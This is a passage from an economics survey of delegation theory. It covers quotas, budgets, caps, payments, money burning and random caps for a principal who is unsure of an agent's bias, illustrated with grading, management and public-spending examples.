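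A similar problem arises if the teacher is equally lenient to both students but cares more about one student's grade. A sufficiently lenient teacher will then give that student the higher grade whatever the quality of the work. Zhang and Zhou assume that the principal does not know how the agent weighs one decision against another. This is why they found no benefit from linking decisions in the worst case, while Frankel found a large one.

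### Quotas when decisions arrive one at a time

A supervisor may have to set one employee's bonus before evaluating the next, and so cannot rank all the employees until the end. The principal can still fix the list of actions and let the agent cross one off with each decision. Frankel calls this rule a sequential quota.

Suppose an agent faces two decisions with uniform states and must take the low action in one and the high action in the other. The second state averages 1/2, so the agent takes the low action first if the first state is below 1/2 and the high action first if it is above. A constant bias doesn't affect this choice, because the agent takes both actions either way.

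To find the best list, the principal works out the average state in which the agent will take each action. Half the time the agent takes the low action first, in a state that averages 1/4. The other half it takes the low action second, in a state that averages 1/2. The average for the low action is therefore 3/8, and by symmetry the average for the high action is 5/8. With the two actions set to these averages, the expected loss is 0.068 per decision and the surplus share is 18.75%.

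With three decisions, the agent takes the lowest action if the first state is below 3/8, the highest if it is above 5/8, and the middle one otherwise. These cutoffs are the average states in which it would later use the lower and the higher of two remaining actions. Repeating this calculation gives the best list for any number of decisions.

| Decisions | Actions under the ranking rule | Surplus share | Actions under the sequential quota | Surplus share |
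|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.333, 0.667 | 33% | 0.375, 0.625 | 18.75% |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 50% | 0.305, 0.5, 0.695 | 30.5% |
| 10 | Ten, from 0.091 to 0.909 | 82% | Ten, from 0.139 to 0.861 | 62% |

The quota's actions lie closer to the middle because the agent must sometimes take an action that doesn't suit the state. The principal also needs more commitment than with a ranking. After the agent takes the low action, 3/8, in the first of two decisions, the principal knows that the state was below 1/2 and would have preferred 1/4.

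Agreement on how to rank the states is no longer enough for aligned delegation. Frankel's counterexample can be read as a manager who must fund exactly one of two projects, each equally likely to be weak, middling or strong. The principal's payoff is 10 for each strong project funded, 10 for each weak project declined, 9 for each middling project declined, and zero otherwise. The manager's payoffs are the same, except that a middling project yields 9 if funded and zero if declined.

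If the manager sees both projects before deciding, it and the principal agree on funding the stronger. But suppose the manager must decide on a middling project before it sees the other one. The principal would decline the middling project, since funding it is worth nothing to the principal and the unseen project has a one-in-three chance of being strong. Declining gives the principal an expected total of 12.3, against 6.3 from funding. The manager expects 6.3 from declining and 12.3 from funding, so it funds the project.

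On average, the principal gets 12 from this manager under the quota and 14 from a manager who shares its preferences. The principal would get 12.7 by declining both projects without asking anyone, so in this example the quota is worse than no delegation.

To prevent such disagreements, the parties must also rank uncertain prospects in the same way. Frankel shows that they do if each party's loss is the squared distance between the state and some increasing function of the action. Every such agent judges an unseen decision by its average state. The function can differ between agents, so they can still be lenient, harsh, cautious or extreme.

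### When the agent also controls the evidence

A quota also aligns an agent that shares the principal's aims but has preferences about the actions themselves, such as a manager who cares about the firm's value but also enjoys running a large division. The agent's payoff is the principal's payoff plus a private term that depends only on the actions. The quota fixes the list of actions in advance, and therefore the total of the private terms, so the agent can affect only the part of its payoff that it shares with the principal. Frankel points out that this works whether the decisions arrive together or in sequence.

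Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, study an agent of this kind who also decides what evidence to produce. In their example, a chief executive preparing to shrink a firm asks each division's manager to design a plan for evaluating staff. The executive doesn't know whether a manager wants a large team or a small one, or which evaluation plans are feasible. The executive commits to a rule for acting on evaluations before the manager chooses a plan and the results come in.

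If the executive does whatever is best given the results, a manager can choose a plan whose results protect the division's headcount. In the worst case, the executive's regret equals the value of full information. The executive could instead threaten to punish any manager who doesn't choose the best plan. That works perfectly when the executive knows which plans are feasible and what the manager wants, but it can cause large losses otherwise.

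A quota, such as dismissing 10% of the division whatever the evaluations show, makes the headcount the same under every plan. The manager's preference about headcount then can't influence the choice of plan, so the manager picks the one that best identifies whom to keep. But 10% may be the wrong number. Bergemann and colleagues prove that it is still best to remove the incentive problem completely and accept the full loss from a wrong quota, rather than compromise between the two. When there are only two possible actions, the best quota makes the largest regret from using one action too often equal to the largest regret from using it too rarely.

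They find that a quota is optimal under max-min, minimax regret and a criterion based on the fraction of the best attainable payoff. For a single decision with an unknown bias, max-min and minimax regret led to different amounts of discretion. With many decisions, the criteria agree on the kind of rule, but the level of the quota may still depend on which criterion is used.

### How many decisions are enough

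With many independent decisions, the frequencies of the states become predictable, so a fixed list loses little. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved a general result of this kind for groups of agents with private preferences. Each agent reports its preferences on many copies of the same problem, and its reports must match the frequencies the designer expects. As the number of copies grows, the loss from having to give agents the right incentives becomes negligible. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in their *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected one of the bounds, but the theorem still holds and the share of lies still goes to zero.

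Frankel extends this to delegation, using a list in which each action appears as often as the principal expects it to be ideal. The loss per decision approaches zero at a rate that doesn't depend on which of the possible agents the principal faces.

These results concern the limit. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, work out how large the errors can be with a given number of decisions. Suppose each decision falls into one of m categories, such as the grade a student deserves. The mismatch is the smallest share of students whose deserved grades would have to change for the class to fit the quota. Then the share of students who get the wrong grade is at most

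(m − 1) × mismatch.

This assumes the agent couldn't gain by shuffling its reports among the categories while keeping their frequencies the same. The factor m − 1 comes from what Ball and Kattwinkel call a "cascade of lies". Suppose five students deserve grades of 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but the quota requires one each of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The teacher could meet the quota with one wrong grade, by giving a 1 to a student who deserves a 0. But the teacher would rather raise four students by one step each, so a mismatch of one grade in five leads to four wrong grades in five.

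If the principal knows the true distribution and sets the quota to match it, the expected share of wrong decisions from random variation alone is at most (m − 1)^(3/2)/(2√N). This bound is 5% for a doctor who decides whether to prescribe a drug to each of 100 patients. For a teacher with 30 students and five grades, it is 73%, and lowering it to 10% would require 1,600 students.

In the running example, such a count overstates the harm to the principal. In the class of five, raising four students by one step produces a total squared loss of 0.25, while the single wrong grade would produce a loss of 1, so the school would also choose the cascade. Ball and Kattwinkel's bound is more informative when all wrong decisions are equally bad, as they might be for some medical treatments.

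### An unusual class under an ordinary curve

All the surplus shares in the table assume that the principal knows how the states are distributed. Ball and Kattwinkel give the example of a class in which every student deserves an A. A forced curve makes the teacher give some of them bad grades, and having more students doesn't help if the curve is wrong.

In the running example, suppose every student is better by an amount s than the school assumed. The ranking stays correct but every grade is too low by s on average, and the expected loss becomes

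s² + 1/[6(N + 1)].

Under full discretion, the loss would be b². With many students, a forced curve therefore does better than full discretion when the school's error about the class is smaller than the teacher's bias. A school that is wrong by 0.05 loses only 0.0025 more than it expected.

A larger error can remove the whole benefit. Suppose the school assumes that quality is uniform on [0,1], but in this class it is uniform on [1/2, 1]. The expected loss under the ranking rule is then 1/12 for any number of students, the same as if every student received 1/2. Full discretion would be better unless the teacher's bias exceeded 0.289.

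The school may know that classes vary without knowing which kind it has. Suppose half of all classes are uniform on [0, 1/2] and half on [1/2, 1]. The best ranking rule then uses grades between 1/4 and 3/4. Even in a very large class, each grade is off by about 1/4, and the surplus share never rises above 25%. Frankel's theorem allows for states that are correlated in this way, so no other rule has a better guarantee against teachers of unlimited bias. The school could improve on this guarantee only with information that the teacher doesn't control. For example, it could use the students' results in an external exam to set a different list of grades for each class.

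Ball and Kattwinkel consider two ways a principal might try to make the quota adjust by itself. The first is to allow a range, say between 10% and 20% A's, but a lenient teacher will then give 20% whether or not the class deserves it. The second is to pick some cases at random, decide them in a fixed way whatever the agent reports, and use the agent's reports on them to estimate the distribution for the remaining cases. Those reports then affect the agent's quota, so the agent has a reason to distort them.

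They prove more generally that no scheme without payments can carry out a decision rule almost perfectly for every distribution near the principal's estimate, even with an unlimited number of decisions, unless the rule always gives the agent one of its favourite outcomes. But with a quota and many decisions, the share of wrong decisions is at most m − 1 times the distance between the quota and the true distribution, and no other scheme without payments has a better general bound. In their example of a regulator that limits a doctor's prescriptions, a quota that understates the population's need by one percentage point leads to the wrong medication for less than 2% of patients.

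The same bound applies when a regulator, for fairness or simplicity, sets the same quota for doctors whose patients differ. A doctor at a pain clinic may have to refuse patients who need opioids, while a doctor with healthier patients has prescriptions to spare. These errors do not average out across doctors, because the quota applies to each doctor separately.

Payments would solve this problem but require different information. Suppose an employee requests support for many projects and values it highly on some and less on others. If the manager charges a price between the two values, the employee will pay for support only on the projects where its value is high, however many there are. The manager doesn't need to estimate how common those projects are but must know roughly what the support is worth to the employee. A quota requires knowing the frequency but not the values, so it suits a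 principal that has good records of past cases and little idea of what the agent wants.

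## Budgets and caps on the total

The ranking rule fixes every grade in advance because some possible teacher would exploit any freedom to change them. A school that knows more about its teacher can allow more freedom. Suppose the school knows that the teacher would shift every grade by the same amount b, but doesn't know the size or sign of b.

The teacher's payoff from giving grade a to a student of quality θ is

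−(a − θ − b)² = −(a − θ)² + 2ba − 2bθ − b².

The first term on the right is the school's own payoff, and the teacher can't influence the last two. Over the whole class, the teacher therefore maximizes

School's payoff + 2b × (sum of the grades).

If the school fixes the sum of the grades, the teacher can only maximize the school's payoff. Frankel calls this rule a budget. The school might require a class average of 3.0, or a firm might give a supervisor $150,000 to divide freely among employees.

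### What a fixed total achieves

With N students whose qualities are independent and uniform on [0,1], the best total is N/2. The teacher gives a student of quality θ the grade 1/2 + θ − M, where M is the class's average quality. In a class of two with qualities 0.9 and 0.7, the grades are 0.6 and 0.4, which preserves the difference in quality, while the ranking rule would give 0.667 and 0.333. Every grade differs from the student's quality by the same amount, 1/2 − M, so the expected loss per student is 1/(12N) and the surplus share is (N − 1)/N.

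When decisions arrive one at a time, the agent doesn't know M, so it chooses each action to make the current error equal the error it expects on each later decision. With two decisions, the first action is 1/4 + θ₁/2 and the second is whatever remains of the total. The expected loss per decision is then 1/16, which gives a surplus share of 25%. With N decisions, the expected loss per decision is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/(12N).

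| Decisions | Ranking | Budget, all states seen first | Sequential quota | Budget, one state at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 18.75% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% | 30.5% | 38.9% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 62% | 71% |

These shares apply when the agent may choose actions outside the range of the states. If four students have qualities of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the total must be 2, both parties want to give the best student 1.25 and the others 0.25.

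No rule has a better guarantee, for much the same reason as with fixed lists. An agent with a very large bias pushes the sum as far as the rule permits, whatever the states are, so the principal loses nothing by fixing the sum in advance.

Frankel's proof requires that the bias could be arbitrarily large, but a much smaller bias is enough when there are two uniform states. In *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, Kleiner (2022) finds that a principal that knows the bias and may use any rule, including lotteries, does best by fixing the sum whenever the bias is at least 1/2. So a principal that thinks such a bias is possible can't improve on the budget's guarantee. With a single decision, the same principal would ignore the agent.

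A budget also requires less knowledge of the states than a ranking does, because the principal needs to know only their average. Suppose the school believes that quality is uniform on [0,1], but in one large class it is uniform on [1/4, 3/4]. The ranking rule spreads the grades too widely and loses 0.021 per student, while the budget loses almost nothing. This advantage disappears if the principal knows nothing about how the states are distributed, the case in which McGovern and colleagues found separate rules optimal.

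### Agents that flatten or exaggerate

A fixed average does nothing to stop a teacher who wants to give every student a B, or one who wants to give many A's and many D's. Suppose the teacher's favourite grade is kθ plus a constant, so that it rises k times as fast with quality as the school would like. Under the budget, the expected loss per student is

[1 + (N − 1)(k − 1)²]/(12N).

At k = 0 the teacher gives everyone the same grade, and the loss is 1/12, the same as with no delegation. The loss is also 1/12 at k = 2, and if k is above 2, the school would do better to fix every grade itself. In a class of 30, the loss under the budget is 0.0028 if k is exactly 1, compared with 0.0054 under the ranking rule. But the budget has the lower loss only if k is between about 0.82 and 1.18.

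The remedy is to fix one more number. When Frankel expands this teacher's payoff, the terms that the teacher can influence are

2k·(sum of aθ) + 2c·(sum of a) − (sum of a²),

where c is the constant. If the school fixes both the sum of the grades and the sum of their squares, only the first term can vary. Any teacher with a positive k then wants to make the sum of aθ as large as possible, which is also what the school wants. Fixing these two sums is the same as fixing the mean and variance of the grades. Frankel proves that this two-moment rule is max-min optimal if the principal must allow for agents with a huge constant and almost no sensitivity to the state.

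With two students, the mean and variance determine both grades, so the two-moment rule is a ranking. With three students the teacher has some freedom, and the surplus share is 55%, between the ranking's 50% and the budget's 67%. In a class of 30, the loss is about 0.0034 for every positive k. This is only 0.0006 more than the budget's loss at its best, so fixing the variance is worthwhile unless the school is very sure that the teacher neither flattens nor exaggerates. The school must also judge correctly how much students differ, which a budget doesn't require.

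### From a fixed total to a ceiling

If the school knows that the teacher tends to grade too high, it can replace "exactly N/2" with "at most N/2". This changes the outcome only in a weak class, where the teacher's favourite grades add up to less than N/2. The teacher then gives those grades, which are each b too high, and the fixed total would have made them even higher. The ceiling is therefore at least as good as the fixed total for every upward bias, so the school can choose it without knowing the size of the bias. But a ceiling does little to protect the school against a harsh teacher.

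A school that also knows the size of the bias can choose a better ceiling. Whenever the ceiling binds, the teacher lowers every grade by the same amount, so the only error is in the average. The problem is then the same as for a single decision, with the average quality M in place of the state. The best ceiling on the average grade equals the average of M over the classes in which it binds.

With two students and a bias of 1/4, the ceiling on the average grade is 0.577. The expected loss is 0.032 per student, and the surplus share is 61%. Fixing the total gives a share of 50%, as does capping each grade separately at 0.75.

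Frankel (2016), in *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, develops this idea for agents with constant biases, using a ceiling on a weighted average of the actions. If the bias on decision i is bᵢ, the expansion above leaves an extra term of 2 × (sum of bᵢaᵢ), so each action should be weighted in proportion to its bias. For example, if a manager's bias toward one project is twice as large as toward another, then once the ceiling is reached, investing one more unit in the first project requires cutting two units from the second.

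Such a ceiling is exactly optimal if the states are independent draws from the same normal distribution. To see why when the biases are equal, suppose the principal could observe the differences between the states but not their average. It would then only need a rule for the average, and the best rule is a cap. With normal states, the differences carry no information about the average, so the same cap is best whatever the differences are. The ceiling lets the agent respond to the differences, which it does as the principal would, so the principal does as well as if it had observed them.

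For other distributions, Frankel shows that suitable ceilings bring the loss per decision close to zero when there are many independent decisions. The average state is then predictable, so the principal can set a tight ceiling that rarely causes a large error. The states can have different distributions, as long as their variances stay within some limit.

With few decisions, a ceiling on the total can be worse than separate caps. For two uniform states and a bias of 0.1, the best ceiling gives an expected loss of 0.0091, while separate caps give 0.0087. Separate caps remain better up to a bias of about 0.148. A ceiling on the total binds only when both states are high together, so it does not constrain the agent when one state is near the top and the other is low. When the bias is small, the principal sets a high ceiling, which leaves more of these cases unconstrained.

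For a bias below 1/2, the best rule differs from both of these: Kleiner finds that its set of permitted combinations is not convex and has a curved boundary, so the rate at which the agent can trade a higher action on one decision for a lower action on the other varies along the boundary. This rule depends on predicting which permitted combination the agent will choose, and the earlier results on gaps suggest avoiding it when the principal is unsure of the agent's trade-offs.

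### Limits on single categories

Limits on individual categories can also help when the agent must divide a fixed amount of resources. In *Delegating Resource Allocation*, Galperti (2015) considers a society that lets its government divide national income between private consumption and several public services. The government knows more than society about the value of each use. It gives private consumption too little weight, but for any given level of public spending, it divides the money among the services as society would. Galperti mostly studies rules that set a floor or a cap for each category.

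The natural remedy is a floor on private consumption, which amounts to a cap on total public spending. When the cap binds, it reduces overspending without affecting how the government divides the remaining public money among services. Capping one service, such as law enforcement, seems a poor remedy because it distorts a division on which both sides agree, and some of the money it frees goes to other services that already receive too much.

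But Galperti proves that even a cap on a single service can be better than full discretion. Some of the money the cap frees goes to private consumption, which society values more at the margin than the government does, so the gain is proportional to the amount moved. When that amount is small, the loss from distorting the division among services is much smaller than the gain, because the government had already balanced the services as society would.

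The size of the bias determines whether the best rule adds caps on individual services to a limit on total spending. The government spends most in total when every service is valuable, but most on one service when that service is much more valuable than the rest. If the bias is weak, society wants a generous limit on the total, which may not bind when only one service is unusually valuable, so the best rule also caps individual services.

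If the bias is strong enough, the limit on total spending binds in every state. Service caps then distort the division of spending without reducing the total, so society should fix the total and let the government divide it freely. A long list of spending limits therefore does not necessarily indicate serious conflict, because an agent with a stronger bias may need only one limit.

The case for service caps also weakens when the government has little private information about individual services. Galperti (2019), in *A theory of personal budgeting*, finds a similar result for people who budget to control their own spending. Budgets for particular goods are useful only if people want to restrain themselves and are unsure how they will want to trade one good against another.

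### An agent with favourites

The constant-bias argument assumes that the principal and the agent agree on the relative importance of each decision, though some decisions may matter more than others. If both count one decision twice as much as another, Frankel's budget fixes a weighted sum in which that decision gets twice the weight.

Suppose a teacher with an upward bias b has two students and cares three times as much about one student's grade as about the other's. The school requires the two grades to add up to 1. The teacher must reduce its favourite grades to meet this total, and takes three quarters of the reduction from the student it cares less about. The school's expected loss per student is

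b²/4 + 5/96.

At b = 1/4 this loss is 0.068, compared with 0.042 for a teacher with equal weights. When b is above 0.354, the school would do better to fix both grades at 1/2. At b = 1 the loss is 0.30, and it keeps rising with b because the budget allows the teacher to give one student a very high grade and the other a very low one. Under a ranking rule, the worst the same teacher could do is always give the favourite the higher grade, for a loss of 0.111.

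Small differences in the weights raise the loss only slightly. If the teacher cares 25% more about one student, the loss at b = 1/4 rises from 0.042 to 0.043. If the school knew that the weights were three to one, it could count the favourite's grade three times in the total, so that raising that grade by one point would use up three points of the budget. The teacher would then make the same error on both grades, and the school's loss would be 0.052 whatever the bias.

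### Rules that use only what the principal knows

A principal that doesn't know the weights can't make this correction. Zhang and Zhou give the example of a government that provides housing and health care. The government can use income and employment data to estimate how needs are distributed, but it has little evidence on how people would trade housing against health care. Unlike two separate programmes, a joint scheme would depend on those trade-offs.

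Zhang and Zhou divide the agent's private information into two parts. The principal has a prior over one part, such as the states, and no prior over the other, such as the agent's weights or bias. They call a rule "knowledge-based" if the action depends only on the first part. Every possible agent must then be willing to report the states honestly, so the principal's expected payoff is the same whichever agent it faces.

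This requirement is strict. A cap fails it when the size of the bias is unknown, because a more biased agent takes a higher action in the same state. The principal also gives up any chance to learn about the agent's preferences and loosen the rule accordingly. The question is when the principal can do this without being worse off.

Zhang and Zhou answer the question by looking for a worst-case agent. Suppose the principal picks one possible set of preferences for each state and designs the best rule for an agent known to have them. If every other possible agent would also report honestly under that rule, the principal gets the same payoff from all of them. The rule is then max-min optimal, meaning that no other rule can guarantee a higher payoff, because none does better against the agent the principal picked.

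When the weights are unknown, the worst-case agent is the one described earlier, which uses the second decision only to break ties on the first. If the states are independent, the principal gains nothing by letting the rule for the second decision depend on the first state, because the first state carries no information about the second. Separate rules for the two decisions also give the best guarantee if the principal knows how each state is distributed but not how the states are related.

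The same argument applies to decisions spread over time when the principal doesn't know how much the agent discounts the future. The agent might care about today and hardly at all about tomorrow, so the principal should set a separate rule for each period.

Frankel's budget fits the framework with a different worst-case agent, whose bias grows without limit. If two reports led to different expected totals, this agent would send the one with the higher total, whatever the states were. For this agent to report honestly, a rule must therefore give every report the same expected total. The bias then no longer affects the agent's choice, so agents with any other bias report honestly too. The budget is the best rule against this worst-case agent. Zhang and Zhou show that Frankel's ranking result has the same structure.

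Choosing wrongly between linked and separate rules can lose the principal much of the surplus. If the principal knows that the bias is 1/4 but not the weights, separate caps give it 50% of the surplus however many decisions there are. If it knows the weights, linking the decisions brings its share close to 100% as their number grows. If it knows neither, and thinks a bias of 1/2 or more is possible, no rule guarantees more than fixing every action at 1/2. That result depends on the possibility that the agent cares almost only about one decision. A school that can rule this out, even without knowing the exact weights, may still do much better with a budget.

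The principal can sometimes do better with a rule that responds to what it doesn't know. Zhang and Zhou describe a seller with two goods. Half of the buyers value each good at 1. The rest value one good at 1 and the other at 0, but the seller doesn't know how many of them want which good. A knowledge-based rule must treat all the single-good buyers alike, and the best such rule sells the two goods as a bundle for 1, earning 1 per buyer. Selling each good separately for 1 earns 1.5 per buyer. If the seller instead knew only that the second group's values for the two goods add up to 1, some of those buyers might value each good at 1/2 and buy nothing at the separate prices. The bundle would then have the best guarantee.

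The wider range of possible preferences removes the gain from separating the buyers, but a wide range alone is not sufficient. Zhang and Zhou's general theorem also requires that agents with the same states be tempted by the same misreport. The 2026 version of their paper adds a partial converse, showing that the principal can sometimes gain by offering agents different outcomes when they are tempted by different misreports.

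## Payments, wasted resources and lotteries

The rules so far only permit or forbid actions. A principal might also charge the agent for high actions, require the agent to waste resources to take them, or leave part of the outcome to chance.

### Charging for high actions

Suppose the principal in the running example knows the bias b and charges the agent 2b for each unit of action. If the agent's total loss, including the charge, is (a − θ − b)² + 2ba, its best action is θ. The principal gets its first best and can return the average charge to the agent as a flat payment.

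A charge also helps if the principal knows what money is worth to the agent but not the size of the bias. If b is uniform on [0, 1/2], a charge of 1/2 per unit makes the agent act as if its bias were b − 1/4, which lies between −1/4 and 1/4. By the earlier result for a bias of unknown direction, the principal should then add a floor of 1/8 and a cap of 7/8. Its expected loss from the decision is 0.016, compared with 0.0465 under the best cap alone.

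Tanner has the principal sell discretion instead. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, which makes the best common cap 0.717. For a slightly higher cap, the agent with a bias of 0.4 would pay up to 0.47 per unit of increase, while the unbiased agent would pay at most 0.08. The increase lowers the principal's payoff by 0.08 per unit if the biased agent buys it, so any price between 0.08 and 0.47 leaves the principal better off. The more biased agent gets more discretion, contrary to the ally principle, because it is willing to pay for it.

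All three schemes require the principal to know how the agent weighs money against the decision. Suppose the agent gives money a weight of w. If the principal charges 1/2 per unit of action, an agent with a bias of 1/4 takes the action θ + (1 − w)/4, which is right for the principal only if w is 1. An agent with w = 0, like Frankel's righteous teacher, ignores the charge and takes its favourite action. An agent with a very large w, like Frankel's apathetic teacher, takes the lowest permitted action in every state. If that action is 0, the principal's expected loss is 1/3, four times the loss from no delegation.

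A principal that considers both agents possible cannot use payments to improve its guarantee. The agent that ignores money treats a scheme with payments as a plain list of actions, so against that agent the scheme does no better than the best list. A cap without payments gives the same result whatever w is, so the principal does not need payments.

Alonso and colleagues reach the same conclusion when the principal knows the agent's favourite action but not its trade-offs. In their extension, the agent's payoff is an unknown function of the action and the state, plus the payment. If the unknown part is small enough, the agent takes whichever action pays most, whatever the state, which leaves the principal worse off than with no delegation. The principal could prevent this by paying the same amount for several actions, but then the agent is choosing from an ordinary delegation set.

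The argument depends on these extreme agents. If the principal knows that the bias is 1/4 and that w is between 1/2 and 3/2, the charge of 1/2 per unit keeps the error to at most 1/8 and the expected loss to at most 0.016, compared with an expected loss of 0.042 under the best cap. The charge still has the better guarantee if w can be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8. A firm that has paid many similar managers may well know that much about them, even if a legislature knows much less about its judges.

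### Paperwork, delay and other burdens

Sometimes the principal can make an action burdensome for the agent but gains nothing from the burden. An employer might require a long written justification for any large purchase, and the hours spent on it benefit nobody. Economists call this money burning. In *Delegation and nonmonetary incentives*, Ambrus and Egorov (2017) use bureaucratic procedures as their leading example. They show that money burning can be part of the best rule for an agent with known preferences, even if the principal can also make limited payments that depend on the action.

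If the principal did not mind the burden, it could impose a burden of 2b per unit of action and get its first best, as with a charge. Usually, though, the principal bears some of the cost. It may pay for the employee's hours, or have to offer a higher salary to fill a job with so much paperwork. Let a burden of t raise the agent's loss by t and the principal's by κt.

When b = 1/4 and κ = 1/3, the best rule puts no burden on actions up to 1/2 and a burden of (a − 1/2)² on each higher action a. An agent whose favourite action is above 1/2 then chooses the action halfway between 1/2 and that favourite. In the highest state, for example, it wants 1.25 and takes 0.875. The principal's expected loss, including its share of the burden, is 0.0391, compared with 0.0417 under the best cap.

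For any κ between b and 1/2, the best rule gives

Expected loss = b² − b³/[3κ(1 − κ)].

At κ = 1/2 this equals b² − (4/3)b³, the loss under the cap of 1 − b. When κ is at least 1/2, the cap is the best rule and burning does not help.

A small change to the cap shows why the boundary is at one half. Suppose that, in the states where the cap binds, the action rises by a small amount ε per unit of state, with its average unchanged. The principal's loss falls by (4/3)b³ε because the action now follows the state slightly. But the agent would choose the higher actions too often unless they carried a burden, and the burden needed to prevent this totals (8/3)b³ε. The principal therefore gains only if it bears less than half of that burden.

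Burning enough resources to remove the bias completely is rarely worthwhile. With b = 1/4 and κ = 1/3, a burden of 1/2 per unit of action would make the agent choose θ in every state, but the principal's share of the burden would average 0.083, as much as it loses with no delegation. Similarly, Gonzalez Morin and Martimort (2026), in *On The (Relative) Merits of Money Burning For Optimal Contracting*, find that burning could secure the first-best output in a related contracting problem, but the principal does better to accept a distorted output and burn resources only as a last resort.

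The boundary of one half is specific to the running example. In *Money burning in the theory of delegation*, Amador and Bagwell (2020) give sufficient conditions for the best rule to include burning and apply them to quadratic preferences with several families of state distributions. They also give conditions under which a cap is best when burning is impossible.

Much less is known when the principal is unsure of the bias. In the worked case, if the bias may be anywhere from 0 to 1/4 and κ is 1/3, the rule with a burden above 1/2 is also the max-min rule, because its loss is largest for a bias of 1/4 and no other rule does better against that agent. The worst-case loss falls only slightly, from 0.0417 to 0.0391. An unbiased agent also bears the burden in high states, and the principal's loss with that agent rises from 0.0052 to 0.0139.

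Even this small improvement requires the principal to know how much the agent minds the burden. A manager with an assistant to fill in the forms may not mind it at all. If the principal cannot rule out such an agent, burning cannot improve the guarantee, for the same reason that payments cannot.

Tanner leaves to future work the question of how a principal with a probability distribution over biases should combine burning with limits on actions. The question remains open, and the theorems for known preferences do not answer it.

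### Drawing the cap at random

A principal that does not know the agent's bias might hope to hedge with a lottery over caps. It would draw a cap at random, announce it and let the agent choose any action up to that cap. A low cap would protect the principal from a heavily biased agent, and a high cap would make better use of an unbiased one.

In the running example, a lottery cannot do this. For a given bias b, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the cap c is

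- b² − (1 − c)² if c is at least b, and
- 2c − 1 if c is below b, since the agent then takes the cap in every state.

Both expressions increase with c for caps up to 1, and both equal 2b − 1 where they meet, at c = b. The expected loss is therefore convex in the cap for every bias. (Caps above 1 can be ignored because they are never better than a cap of 1.) The average of a convex function over a lottery is at least its value at the lottery's average, so a fixed cap equal to the lottery's average cap does at least as well as the lottery for every bias.

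The fixed cap's loss is no larger than the lottery's for any bias, so its average loss, worst-case loss and largest regret are no larger either. The result extends to regret because regret is the loss minus a benchmark that depends only on the bias. For example, a lottery that sets the cap at 0.5 or 0.9 with equal chance loses 0.012 more than a fixed cap of 0.7 for every bias from 0 to 1/2.

When the principal minimizes average loss over known probabilities, at least one cap in a lottery does as well as the lottery itself, because the lottery's expected loss is an average of the losses from its caps. This argument doesn't extend to the worst case, because a cap that does well against one bias may do badly against another. In the worst case, convexity rules out any gain from hedging between caps.

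Tanner's proofs show that the loss is also convex in the cap under other loss functions that rise ever more steeply with distance. The distribution of the state matters more. If losses are squared and the state has density f and cumulative distribution F, the loss is convex in the cap as long as f/(1 − F) stays below 1/b at the state where the cap starts to bind. This condition can fail when much of the probability falls in a narrow range of states.

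Jia shows that a random cap can help a principal that knows the agent's bias but knows only the average of the state. Suppose the bias is 1/4, and the agent's favourite action lies between 0 and 1 and averages 1/2. If the agent always wants 1/2, a cap of 0.75 never binds and the principal loses 0.0625, while a cap of 0.25 gives the principal its preferred action. If the agent wants 0 half the time and 1 the other half, the principal loses 0.156 with the cap of 0.25 but only 0.031 with the cap of 0.75.

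Every fixed cap has a worst-case loss of at least 0.0625 here, so none does better than full discretion. Jia's best lottery sets the cap at 0.75 half the time and at 0.25 about 7% of the time. Otherwise it draws a cap between the two, with higher values more likely. Its worst-case loss is 0.054, and Jia proves that no other scheme, including one with random actions, has a lower worst-case loss. The worst distribution of states for this lottery has f/(1 − F) equal to 1/b over a range, so every cap from 0.25 to 0.75 gives the same loss under that distribution.

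The hedge works only if the principal judges the lottery before the draw and if the distribution of states does not depend on the cap drawn. Literal lotteries over legal limits are uncommon, as Jia acknowledges, though banks have randomized credit-line extensions in field experiments.

The convexity argument covers only lotteries over caps. For biases up to B, no lottery of any kind can improve on the max-min cap of 1 − B, because Goltsman and colleagues proved that nothing does better against an agent whose bias is known to be B. Tanner leaves open whether more elaborate random schemes could lower the average loss when the bias is uncertain.

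### Random actions under a fixed rule

The principal can also announce one rule that assigns each request a lottery over actions. In the running example with a known bias, the added variance hurts both parties equally, like a burden with κ = 1, so the plain cap remains better.

Kováč and Mylovanov (2009), in *Stochastic mechanisms in settings without monetary transfers*, prove more generally that the best rule involves no random actions if payoffs are quadratic and the distribution of the state and the agent's bias together meet a regularity condition. An earlier version (2006) includes an example outside these conditions in which random actions bring the outcome arbitrarily close to the first best.

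Such a result is possible when the agent dislikes extreme actions much more than the principal does. Suppose the agent has a bias of 1/4 and its loss is the squared distance from its ideal action, while the principal's loss is the absolute distance from its own ideal. The principal grants any request a, except that with probability a/20,000 it takes the action 100 instead. This small risk affects the agent almost exactly as a charge of 1/2 per unit of action would, so the agent requests very nearly θ. The principal's expected loss is below 0.01, compared with 0.19 under the best cap.

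The scheme fails if the principal is wrong about the agent's trade-offs. An agent that cared about absolute distance would care little about the risk and would take its favourite action, for a loss of about 0.25. Jia points out that Alonso and colleagues' case for sets without gaps compares only deterministic sets, so it does not show whether some other lottery could help a principal unsure of these trade-offs.

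Frankel's quotas use random actions for another purpose, to align the agent when some decisions matter more than others. Suppose a teacher must give one student 1/3 and the other 2/3, and both the teacher and the school give the first student's grade double weight. A teacher with bias b gives the first student the higher grade whenever 4θ₁ − 2θ₂ + 2b is greater than 1. The bias now affects the choice, and a teacher whose bias is above 1.5 always gives the first student the higher grade.

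Frankel's solution is to use three grades and ask the teacher only to rank the students. If the first student is weaker, the school picks that student's grade at random, with equal chance of low or medium, and gives the other student the high grade. If the first student is stronger, that student has an equal chance of medium or high, and the other student gets the low grade. Since the first student's grade counts twice as much as the other's, each of the three grades has the same expected weight under either ranking, so a lenient teacher gains nothing by misreporting.

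With uniform states, the best three grades are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The surplus share is 22%, compared with 33% when the two students count equally. For N decisions of differing importance, the rule generally needs 2N − 1 actions.

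## Caps and floors in tariffs, savings and monetary policy

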